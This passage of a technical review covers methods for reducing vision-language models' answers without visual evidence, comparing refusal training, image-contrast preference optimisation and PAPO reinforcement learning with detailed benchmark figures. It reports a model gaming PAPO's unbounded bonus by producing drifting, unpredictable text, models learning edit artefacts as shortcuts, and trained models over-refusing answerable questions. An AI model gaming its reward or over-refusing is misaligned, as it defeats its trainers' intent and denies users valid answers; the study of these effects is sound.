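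They call this share the mirage rate, after the behaviour Asadi and colleagues described. A language model judges the replies using a caption of each picture. Human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts, so the rates are probably too high both before and after training.

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains only the connecting network, teaching it to match a question with its own image rather than with four wrong ones. By itself, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The second stage shows each of 3,000 questions with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field (another chest X-ray, say) and a wrong one from a different field. The model is trained to give the normal answer for the right image and a sentence declining to answer for the other three. In all fifteen training runs, covering ten models, the mirage rate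 fell, from a range of 45–88% to 3–18%.

### Missing evidence or a familiar mark

A model can learn to decline to answer by recognising that evidence is missing, or by recognising whatever the researchers did to the picture. To test which of these a model learns, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on subsets of their four kinds of picture. The first three columns give the mirage rate for each kind of unusable picture, and the last two show how the model behaves when it gets the right picture.

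| Training pictures | Black | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Declined with right picture | Accuracy with right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% | 49% |
| Right only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% | 56% |
| Right and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% | 59% |
| Right and both wrong kinds | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% | 47% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% | 52% |

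The third row shows the failure most clearly. After training with black pictures, the model declined every black picture but answered 92% of the questions paired with a wrong picture, far more than before training. It had learned to decline black pictures without learning to check for evidence. Training on wrong pictures generalized better, since a model trained on both kinds of wrong picture also declined most black pictures, though it had seen none in training.

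The wrong pictures did not have to be similar to the right one. Random pictures gave 16% in the same-field column, against 17% for similar ones. (Feng's mismatched images, which did harm, were not meant to trigger refusals.) Training on unanswerable questions about the right picture, with the same refusal sentence as the target, left the overall mirage rate at 77%. So the model learned to decline from the changed pictures rather than from practice at writing refusals.

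The training also generalized to new material. When one field was left out of training, the mirage rate on that field averaged 9.0%, against 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. On MMStar, a separate benchmark for which Ahmed and colleagues made the wrong pictures by another method, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. The training was less effective when the wrong picture resembled the right one. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate on these pictures fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The hardest cases were chest X-rays, where declining requires seeing that the particular scan does not show what the question asks about.

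Xu and colleagues tested their model on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence. It output "unknown" for 64.1% of them when a mask covered the evidence, and for 61.4% when a different picture replaced the original. The replacement pictures contain no mask, so the model cannot have learned only that masks mean "unknown". It still answered more than a third of the questions in each test.

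Inpainting leaves subtler marks than a mask. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find camouflaged animals and to report that there is none when an inpainting model has removed the animal. It drew a box on the original and abstained on the altered image in 80.0 to 90.8% of test pairs. However, the same inpainting model produced the training and test images, and the training pairs include no inpainted images that still contain the animal. Without such images, which would serve the same purpose as the irrelevant masks in *DeFacto*, some of the abstentions could be responses to inpainted texture.

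Edits can be easy to detect. TUBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, made some of its items by blanking cells in tables. *From Knowing to Abstaining* trained a small classifier on a model's internal state after the model had received the image but not the question, and the classifier identified the unanswerable items in that group with over 99% accuracy. Without the question, it had no way to tell which cell mattered, so it must have detected the blanks. Image size is another cue. The edited photographs of Luo and colleagues mostly differ in size from the originals, for example 1024 pixels a side against 450. Human annotators also gave them an average artefact score of 2.8 out of 5, against 1.4 for the originals. The size difference matters little when testing a model that has not been trained on such pairs, but training on them would reward a model for detecting it.

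The older VQA methods removed objects from a list instead of painting over them, so a model could learn to treat a shorter list as a sign that the evidence is gone. Teney and colleagues built a test that keeps only the objects people looked at, so the list is short but the evidence is there. Their simpler system scored 40.6% on this test with or without altered training images, though those images had improved its score on the full test. With the gradient loss, it scored 38.3%. This is weak evidence that the training taught some distrust of short lists.

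### Refusing questions that have an answer

A model that always declines would have a mirage rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside the share of answerable questions that the model declines. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ahmed and colleagues found that this share rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. The runs with the lowest mirage rates declined the most answerable questions. In the worst case, a run of InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of answerable questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

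Accuracy in the other runs stayed close to that of the original models, or rose. Comparing with the original models understates the accuracy lost by adding the other pictures, because fine-tuning on the right pictures alone also improves accuracy. In the table above, fine-tuning on the right pictures alone reached 56%, and fine-tuning on all four pictures reached 52%.

Some of the unnecessary refusals result from where the model sets its threshold for declining. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the first word of the refusal by a fixed amount, without further training. In one run this cut unnecessary refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. At equal rates of unnecessary refusal, the mirage rates of this run and another that had declined far less often differed by at most 2.7 points. The random seed therefore affected how readily the model declined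 much more than how well it told good pictures from bad ones.

They also compared their training with a filter on the original model. The filter used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to reject questions whose picture did not seem to match. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the filter matched the trained model's 6.0% mirage rate and made slightly fewer unnecessary refusals (25.8% against 29.2%). The trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%), but both fell short of the original model's 55.2%.

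Asking the model to judge answerability has a similar drawback. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tests models on unedited photographs, half of them paired with a question that cannot be answered from the photograph. Three commercial models declined only 16.3% of these unanswerable questions when asked only to answer. When asked whether each question was answerable, they identified 94.9% of the unanswerable ones but also rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones.

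Xu and colleagues do not report how often their model says "unknown" to answerable questions. Its higher accuracy on every benchmark suggests that the problem is not severe, but gains on other questions could hide some of these errors. Chen and colleagues' system could not refuse to answer, so the nearest equivalent is its drop in accuracy on VQA v2, which was mostly on yes/no questions (from 77.85% to 73.25%).

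Li and colleagues' reward includes a part that totals zero if the model always draws a box or always abstains, and four points if it draws a correct box on the original image and abstains on the altered one. A correct box on the original earns one point, and a box on the altered image loses one. Abstaining earns two points on the altered image and loses two on the original. Getting both images right earns one more point. Their pair accuracy implies that the model failed to draw a box on at most a fifth of the originals. When they removed the coupling between the two images from the reward, pair accuracy fell to between 1.4 and 5.2%, although the model still found the animals well when they were present.

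Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, trains a small classifier on the scores that the model gives its possible first words and sets the threshold by how many correct answers it may lose. When the classifier flags a question, "none of the above" replaces the answer. At a strict setting, it abstained correctly on 74.05% of unanswerable questions and lost 8 correct answers. A method that tunes the model itself abstained correctly on 64.65% and lost 62, but it also corrected 41 wrong answers, which the classifier cannot do because it can only replace an answer with an abstention. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals abstained correctly more often than the classifier but lost more correct answers.

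Such a light intervention can work partly because models often internally represent that evidence is missing but don't act on it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of short physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. Simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of video apart from a model's internal state, with an AUC of up to 0.91, although all sixteen models rarely abstained on their own. Shifting the state of a single layer in one direction made a model abstain, and shifting it in the opposite direction stopped it from abstaining. Training a model to decline may therefore mostly teach it to use a signal it already has, which need not make it better at reading pictures that do contain the answer. The model trained by Ahmed and colleagues scored 56.7% on HallusionBench, whose paired questions test whether answers follow the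 picture, compared with 56.2% before training.

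## Preference training that compares two versions of an image

Training a model to write "unknown" requires a target sentence for the altered image. Preference training does not always need one. It takes a response that suits the original image and trains the model to give it a higher probability with that image than with the altered copy. These methods adapt DPO, which compares two responses to one prompt.

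### From two responses to two images

The DPO loss is easier to read with a shorthand for how far training has moved a response. For a response *y* to image *I* and question *x*, let

$$\ell(y \mid I) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I, x)}$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the frozen copy of its starting point. A value of 1 means that training has made the response 2.7 times as probable. The DPO loss is then

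$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+ \mid I) - \ell(y^- \mid I)]\big)$$

Before training, both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the usual setting in these studies, a shift of +1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.47.

Standard preference training compares two responses to the same image. If the rejected response is clumsily worded, the model can learn to avoid it from the wording alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images scored about the same, even slightly better, on MMHal-Bench, which measures invented content in answers about photographs.

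Their method, mDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a comparison in which only the image differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+ \mid I) - \ell(y^+ \mid I')]\big)$$

The altered image *I′* is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. DPO can reduce its loss even while the preferred response becomes much less likely. For example, lowering the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and that of the rejected one by 9 also gives a loss of 0.47. To discourage this, a third loss, the anchor, adds −log σ(βℓ(*y⁺* | *I*)), which grows as the preferred response loses probability.

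Bunny's MMHal-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.11 before preference training, 2.28 after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were 2.19, 2.14 and 2.39. Some of Bunny's improvement may come from less complete descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures the share of visible objects a description mentions, Bunny's coverage fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such caution. The image comparison makes the whole response less likely for the altered image, including the parts that are still true. If the response is "a cat sits beside a blue bowl" and the altered image lacks only the cat, training also discourages the model from mentioning the bowl, which is still visible. When they added image comparisons with masked objects to an existing preference method, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions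 that mentioned an absent object fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. Scores on four general benchmarks also fell, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### Comparing in both directions

A crop or a noisy copy is also easy to recognise as the wrong image. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that a model can learn to reject corrupted pictures without comparing any detail with the text. Their method, S-VCO, uses two complete pictures that differ in one respect, each with its own correct response. Call them *I* with *y* and *I′* with *y′*, and write ∅ for a run without an image. The loss for the first response is

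$$\mathcal{L}(I, y, I') = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(y \mid I) - \ell(y \mid \varnothing)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(y \mid \varnothing) - \ell(y \mid I')]\big)$$

The first part of the loss trains the model to make the response more likely with the matching image than with no image, and the second part trains it to make the response less likely with the contradicting image than with no image. S-VCO adds the same loss with the roles exchanged, 𝓛(*I′*, *y′*, *I*). Each image is therefore the correct one in half of the comparisons, so the model can no longer use traces of editing to tell which image to reject.

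The training set has about 11,000 pairs of images that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a left-right arrangement. Wu and colleagues kept only the edited pairs with low similarity under DINOv2 and high similarity under SigLIP, an encoder of the kind vision-language models use. Current models tend to miss such differences. GPT-4o then rewrote the captions as questions and answers.

The table gives the average improvement over the untrained model on nine measures, as a percentage of the untrained model's score. "Ordinary data" means a standard set of preferred and rejected responses, without paired images.

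| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordinary data | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO, ordinary data | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO, image pairs | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO, image pairs | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO, image pairs | +12.2% | +8.6% |
| S-VCO without the exchanged half | | +6.0% |

Plain DPO on the image pairs achieved more than half of S-VCO's gain on both models, so much of the benefit comes from the data. This is probably because the rejected response, which describes the other picture, is as fluent as the preferred one, so the two can only be told apart by using the image. The average also gives much weight to hallucination, with two measures from MMHal-Bench contributing about 5 of the 12.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

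### Comparing sight with blocked sight

VIGIL, the method of Xiao and colleagues, does not need a second picture. Its blind condition is the blocked attention to the picture that did best in their comparison of constructions. Writing ∅ now for this blocked state, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CVD}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+ \mid I) - \ell(y^+ \mid \varnothing)]\big)$$

(CVD stands for counterfactual visual decoupling.) This has the same form as the first part of S-VCO's loss, with a different blind condition. The frozen copy runs with the same attention block as the model in training, so the terms can be regrouped:

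$$\ell(y^+ \mid I) - \ell(y^+ \mid \varnothing) = \mathrm{VIG}_\theta(y^+) - \mathrm{VIG}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)$$

The bracketed term is the visual information gain of the preferred response in the current model minus its gain in the starting model. The loss falls when the image contributes more to the response than it did before training.

VIGIL adds this loss to DPO with a variable weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VIGIL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+, y_{\mathrm{hard}}) + \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CVD}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \tanh\big|\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid \varnothing, x)\big|$$

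Xiao and colleagues generate the rejected response *y*_hard by prompting the starting model to include plausible details that are not in the image. The constant λ is 1. The gate α is close to 1 when the model finds the response equally likely with and without seeing the image, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two likelihoods grows. Training therefore concentrates on responses that the model could have produced without seeing the image.

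Xiao and colleagues trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for one pass over 120,000 preference pairs. Of these, 45% concern hallucination and grounding, 25% general questions about images, 15% text and charts, and 15% mathematics and spatial reasoning. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, F1 on the adversarial part of POPE was 80.5 before preference training, 82.8 after DPO and 86.9 after VIGIL. The 72-billion-parameter version had a larger gain over DPO, 5.3 points. VIGIL trained on a quarter of the data matched the average score of DA-DPO, which weights preference pairs by difficulty, trained on all of it.

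Xiao and colleagues grouped questions by how much a model's predictions changed without the image. VIGIL's lead over DPO was largest on the questions that depended most on the image, where it scored 87.5 against 78.2. On the questions that depended least, VIGIL scored 89.2 against 88.5.

They also tested localisation on RefCOCOg, where the model must draw a box around an object that a phrase describes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Accuracy was 45.2% before preference training, 44.8% after DPO and 49.5% after VIGIL, although the training did not use boxes as targets. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because it is hard to guess where an object is from the phrase alone.

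### Checking VIGIL's numbers

Xiao and colleagues overstate VIGIL's gain over DPO in one comparison. They report scores of 88.5 for VIGIL and 82.8 for DPO on the random part of POPE, which asks about absent objects picked at random. But their main results list 82.8 as DPO's score on the adversarial part. Its score on the random part is 86.2, so the gain is 2.3 points instead of 5.7. Their adversarial scores for LLaVA-OneVision-7B are also identical to those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under all four training methods. This is probably a copying error, and it means the POPE results don't support the claim that the method carries over to LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

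The model that Xiao and colleagues start from also looks weak. It scored 80.5 on the adversarial part of POPE and 85.1 on the random part, while *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.9 and 89.0 for the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VIGIL's scores of 86.9 and 88.5 are 2.0 points above the released model's on the adversarial part and 0.5 below on the random part. Differences in prompts or scoring could explain part of the gap, so the two papers' numbers are not strictly comparable. But VIGIL may partly be restoring ability that the model lost in an earlier round of fine-tuning.

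A test of the components raises a similar doubt. Without the sight-against-blind comparison, VIGIL scored 85.3 on the random part, below plain DPO's 86.2, despite keeping its harder rejected responses. Either those responses lower the score when used alone, or scores vary by about a point between runs. Xiao and colleagues credit the comparison with 3.2 points, which is therefore a generous estimate of what it adds to DPO.

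The gate formula does not make clear whether the gap is summed or averaged over the response's tokens. On the questions that depend most on the image, the mean gap was 1.2 before preference training, 2.1 after DPO and 7.2 after VIGIL. If the gate uses these numbers directly, α is 0.17 at a gap of 1.2 and 0.03 at 2.1. The comparison would then be nearly off at the gap DPO already reaches, and could hardly raise the mean to 7.2. If the gate uses the per-token average instead, a gap of 2.1 over twenty tokens is about 0.1 per token, and α is 0.90. The formula shows the probability of the whole response, which implies a sum, but the large effect of removing the comparison fits an average better. Anyone who reimplements the method will have to try both.

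The absolute value in the gate causes a separate problem. A response that is *more* likely without the picture, with a gap of −2, gets the same weight of 0.04 as one with a gap of +2. If gaps of that size occur, training would barely correct some of the worst cases.

A larger gap does not necessarily mean that the model looks more closely at the picture either. The loss falls by the same amount whether the response becomes more likely with the picture or less likely without it, and no other part of the loss involves the blind state, in which attention to the picture is blocked. The entropy of the model's predictions in that state rose from 0.65 after DPO to 1.88 after VIGIL. Measured in natural logarithms, this is like going from an even choice among about two options to one among six or seven. So part of the wider gap comes from lower confidence in the blind state. A model could learn to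 be less confident there by recognising that state, much as one model in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues learned to recognise black pictures. Xiao and colleagues do not report the two sides of the gap separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Contrasting the images at answer time

Visual contrastive decoding needs no training. The software runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy for every token, then favours tokens that the original made more likely. Zhang and colleagues use this form, where *z* is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability:

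$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda)\, z(I) - \lambda\, z(I')$$

With λ = 1, a token's new probability is proportional to *p*²/*q*, where *p* is its probability with the original image and *q* its probability with the distorted one. Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.50 and "purple" 0.45 for an image of a purple banana, and 0.90 and 0.02 for a heavily blurred copy. Their new weights are 0.28 and 10.1, so "purple" becomes much more likely than "yellow". A nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 for the original and 0.0000001 for the blurred copy would have a weight of 10, almost as much as "purple". The method therefore considers only tokens that are reasonably likely with the original image.

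In tests by Xiao and colleagues, contrastive decoding raised the starting model's adversarial POPE score from 80.5 to 84.0, just over half of VIGIL's improvement over the same model, but each token took 1.78 times as long. Adding contrastive decoding to VIGIL raised the score only from 86.9 to 87.1, which suggests that the two methods correct much the same errors. Contrastive decoding does not always help. It lowered average POPE F1 from 85.1 to 84.5 in the results that Zhang and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

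### The term that does not cancel

Comparing two images has a theoretical weakness that comparing two responses lacks. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, give the derivation. DPO assumes a hidden reward *r*(*I*, *y*) for each response and looks for the model that earns the most reward while staying close to the frozen copy. That model has the probabilities

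$$\pi^*(y \mid I) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I)\, e^{r(I, y)/\beta}}{Z(I)}, \qquad Z(I) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I)\, e^{r(I, y)/\beta}$$

(The question *x* is the same throughout and left out here.) The normalising term *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. It cannot be computed in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(I, y) = \beta\, \ell(y \mid I) + \beta \log Z(I)$$

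DPO also assumes that the probability of preferring one option to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. For two responses to one image, log *Z*(*I*) appears in both rewards and cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. For one response and two images, the difference is

$$r(I, y) - r(I', y) = \beta\,[\ell(y \mid I) - \ell(y \mid I')] + \beta \log \frac{Z(I)}{Z(I')}$$

and the losses of mDPO and S-VCO omit the last term.

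The omitted term can be large. Suppose β = 1 and a frozen model, shown either a yellow banana or a purple one, answers "yellow" with a probability of 0.9 and "purple" with 0.1. If the right answer has a reward of 2 and the wrong one 0, *Z* is 6.75 for the yellow banana and 1.64 for the purple one. The best model then answers "yellow" with a probability of 0.985 for the yellow banana and 0.549 for the purple one, so the bracket is 0.58. The true difference in reward for "yellow" is 2, and the missing 1.42 is the logarithm of 6.75/1.64.

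Liu and colleagues also show that the omission changes the size of each update but not its direction. The update is scaled by σ(−*u*) instead of σ(−*u* − *c*), where *u* is the bracket times β and *c* is the omitted term. At the start of training on the banana pair, σ(−*u*) is 0.50 and σ(−*u* − *c*) is 0.20, so the usual loss makes the update about two and a half times as large as the theory prescribes. Across a dataset, some pairs get too much weight and others too little.

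### Keeping the image fixed

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing responses again. Their method, SymMPO, also gives each picture its own correct response, and uses each response as the rejected one for the other picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y \mid I) - \ell(y' \mid I)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y' \mid I') - \ell(y \mid I')]\big)$$

Each bracket contains a single image, so *Z* cancels. S-VCO compares images in both directions, which groups the same four quantities differently. The omitted terms are then log *Z*(*I*)/*Z*(*I′*) for one direction and its negative for the other. They would cancel if the brackets were added directly, but each bracket first passes through its own logistic function. The symmetry that Wu and colleagues introduced to discourage shortcuts therefore also removes part of this error.

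On LLaVA-1.5-7B with identical training data, AMBER accuracy was 71.3% for DPO, 80.6% for mDPO and 82.6% for SymMPO. SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO, an anchor and a penalty that keeps the two brackets similar in size. Without 𝓛_pair it still scored 81.7%, so most of its lead over DPO on this benchmark came from the other parts. Plain DPO did best on Object-HalBench, which checks long descriptions for invented objects. It invented objects in 12.9% of its descriptions, against 19.5% for SymMPO and 19.9% for mDPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the machine-written captions used to build their training data covered fine detail poorly.

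Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, put both pictures into one prompt and tell the model which one to answer about. The two responses then share the same input, so *Z* cancels. Because people usually supply one picture, their method, IC-VCO, also trains on single images and pulls the single-image preferences towards those from the two-image prompt. They made 19,453 training pairs with an image editor that changes only one detail.

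The next table gives their average scores on five benchmarks after training on these edited pairs. The SymMPO entry leaves out its ordinary DPO part.

| Method | What the added loss compares | Does *Z* cancel? | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | (no added loss) | yes | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | images | no | 62.02 | 66.24 |
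| S-VCO | images | no | 61.41 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | responses | yes | 62.11 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | responses | yes | 63.35 | 66.82 |

SymMPO scores within 0.7 points of mDPO and S-VCO on both models, and slightly below both on LLaVA-OneVision, which suggests that the omitted term does not do serious harm. S-VCO also does not repeat the large lead over mDPO that Wu and colleagues found, even though LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave is one of the models they used. IC-VCO leads on both models, but it differs from the other methods in more than the cancellation. Removing its anchor loss lowered its score by 2.2 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, more than any other removal. IC-VCO's score on AMBER's questions about relations between objects fell from 74.5 to 70.5, possibly because only 828 of the edits concern relations.

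Deng and colleagues tried to measure the harm directly. On synthetic pairs, a single-image loss that compares images scored 1.97 points below one that compares responses, and on edited pairs it scored 0.56 points below. The two losses also differ in what they train the model to do, so the gap doesn't isolate the harm from the missing term. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues found that comparing images helped. Their method compares responses to one image and adds a loss that compares a response across two versions of that image. Removing the added loss lowered POPE F1 from 87.4 to 86.2.

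HII-DPO also keeps the image fixed, but because Yang and colleagues worry about penalising true content. They mask an object in a photograph, prompt the model for ten descriptions, and keep the image if at least five mention the missing object. They then build pairs of descriptions that are identical up to one sentence, with an absent object mentioned only in the rejected version. Both descriptions belong to the masked image, so *Z* cancels, but training never compares the masked image with the original. On about 800 test images with masked objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the masked object in 68.6% of its descriptions before training and 18.8% after, compared with 53.2% after mDPO. Training and testing use the same kind of mask, which probably inflates the improvement. However, the share of descriptions with an invented object also fell on ordinary photographs, from 52.7% to 4.0%.

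### Whether the objection covers VIGIL

VIGIL compares one response across two states, so the objection applies to it. Xiao and colleagues apply the same attention block to the frozen copy as to the model in training. This makes the two log-ratios comparable but does not remove *Z*, which sums over the frozen model's predictions with the picture in the seeing state and without it in the blind state.

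The objection undermines only one of VIGIL's two justifications. Xiao and colleagues begin by requiring the average visual information gain to stay above a threshold, which involves neither a hidden reward nor the normalising term *Z*. *Z* matters only when they turn this constraint into a DPO-style preference for the seeing state. A loss that rewarded the gain directly could decrease without limit as the blind probability approached zero. The logistic function prevents this by weakening the gradient as the gain rises above its starting value. VIGIL's loss is therefore reasonable as a capped reward for information gain, even though it doesn't follow from DPO's theory.

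SymMPO's fix would be hard to apply to VIGIL, because a model that cannot see the image has no correct description to prefer. Liu and colleagues had this problem when they used black images as the second picture, the only type of altered image for which SymMPO did worse than mDPO. The natural response when the model cannot see is to say that no picture is visible, and adding that response would turn VIGIL into a form of refusal training.

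## Reinforcement learning that rewards dependence on the picture

Preference training starts from responses that someone has already judged good or bad. GRPO scores responses that the model has just written, usually with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training then makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt:

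$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of five responses are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82.

Suppose a model answers "yellow" for every banana. All five responses get a reward of 1 if the banana is yellow and 0 if it is green. The five rewards are equal in both cases, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model got "yellow" from the picture or from the word "banana".

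*Evidence-RL* makes this last point formally. If a reward depends only on the question and the written answer, it cannot separate a model that looks at the picture from one that writes the same answers without looking. This applies to a judge that reads only text, but less to a reward that checks answers against a reference. The right answer depends on the picture, so a model that looks will be right more often when, for example, bananas come in several colours. When the question already predicts the answer, though, rewarding correctness only weakly rewards looking.

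Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO and sorted 200 of its wrong answers by hand to see which errors remained after training. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for instance by attaching a length to the wrong side of a triangle. The rest involved faulty reasoning, arithmetic slips, or final answers that contradicted the reasoning.

### A bonus for needing the picture

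Their method, PAPO (perception-aware policy optimization), adds a term that grows when the picture makes a difference. The model writes a response with the original picture. Software then computes the probabilities of the same words a second time, with about 60% of the picture's patches blackened. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}\right) - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}]$$

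The first part is ordinary GRPO, including its reference penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The second, weighted by γ, is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original picture and with the masked one. The last two terms penalize high entropy in each set of predictions, and Wang and colleagues use them only where training would otherwise break down.

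The method needs no labels beyond the final answers. But the new term encourages a response that misreads the picture as much as it encourages a correct one, and only the GRPO part discourages misreadings.

The paper's printed formulas leave some doubt about how strong that encouragement is, because Wang and colleagues print the estimator of the divergence with its ratio upside down. Let *p* be a word's probability with the original picture and *q* its probability with the masked one. With the standard ratio, *q*/*p*, the gradient raises log *p* with a strength of 1 − *q*/*p* and lowers log *q* with the same strength. A word that is ten times as likely with the picture gets a push of 0.9, and the limit is 1. A word that is 500 times less likely with the picture gets a push of 499 in the opposite direction. With the printed ratio, *p*/*q*, the pushes have the same signs, but the ones with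 no limit fall on words that the picture supports. Either version can therefore produce a very large update from a single word.

The entropy terms have a similar problem. The paper describes them as keeping entropy low but defines *H* as log π, whereas entropy is the average of −log π. As written, the formula would make the model's own words less likely and so raise the entropy. The error is probably in the notation, but anyone who reimplements the method should follow the released code for both signs.

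### How much accuracy it adds

Wang and colleagues trained for two passes, with five responses per prompt, on ViRL39K, a set of about 38,900 questions on mathematics, science, charts and social topics. They averaged nine scores on reasoning benchmarks, with one score covering a subset of another's questions. The table compares each training method with and without PAPO's additions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong.

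| Model | Method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.84 | 49.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO, no reference penalty | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, no reference penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO with an entropy term | 62.27 | 63.16 |

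The paper's main result is a gain of 4.4 to 17.5% relative to the baseline's score on each benchmark. The top figure comes from the seventh row, where the baseline's training collapsed in its later stages. An appendix repeats the comparison with an entropy term added to DAPO, which delayed the collapse. In that comparison, PAPO's lead shrinks from 8.15 points to 0.89.

The gains over GRPO are 2 to 3 points. At 7 billion parameters, however, most of the gain comes from one benchmark, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. The average gain on the other eight scores is 1.3 points. Models also seem able to do well on the counting test for reasons unrelated to the new term. The DAPO model that collapsed scored 90.05%, and a PAPO run that collapsed late in training scored 92.50%.

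Removing the reference penalty from GRPO helped about as much as adding PAPO's term. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 50.18, compared with 49.92 for PAPO. Adding PAPO's term as well gained this model another 3 points but the larger one only 0.17, which is within the variation that other studies find between training runs. NoisyRollout, which mixes responses written for clean and distorted pictures, also scored higher than PAPO on the smaller model, at 50.61. Combining NoisyRollout with PAPO raised the score to 51.89.

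The errors changed in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues gave the PAPO model 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the picture. The PAPO model answered 41% correctly, also misread the picture in 24%, and made a different kind of error in 25%.

### How a model games the term

PAPO's KL divergence term has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without getting better at anything. Wang and colleagues found this when they varied the term's weight γ on the 3-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 gave average scores of 48.55, 49.26 and 49.92, against 47.92 for plain GRPO. Doubling the weight again to 0.04 cut the score to 34.38. The 7-billion-parameter model was more sensitive and collapsed at 0.02 unless they added the entropy terms. Using the fully black images described earlier also made the collapse happen sooner.

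A collapsed model often starts a response on topic and then drifts into unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, rated these responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of the GRPO model. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from word to word. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write unpredictable text. This fits the arithmetic above. Changing the picture can easily multiply or divide an unlikely word's tiny probability many times over, and one such word can outweigh a whole response of sensible ones.

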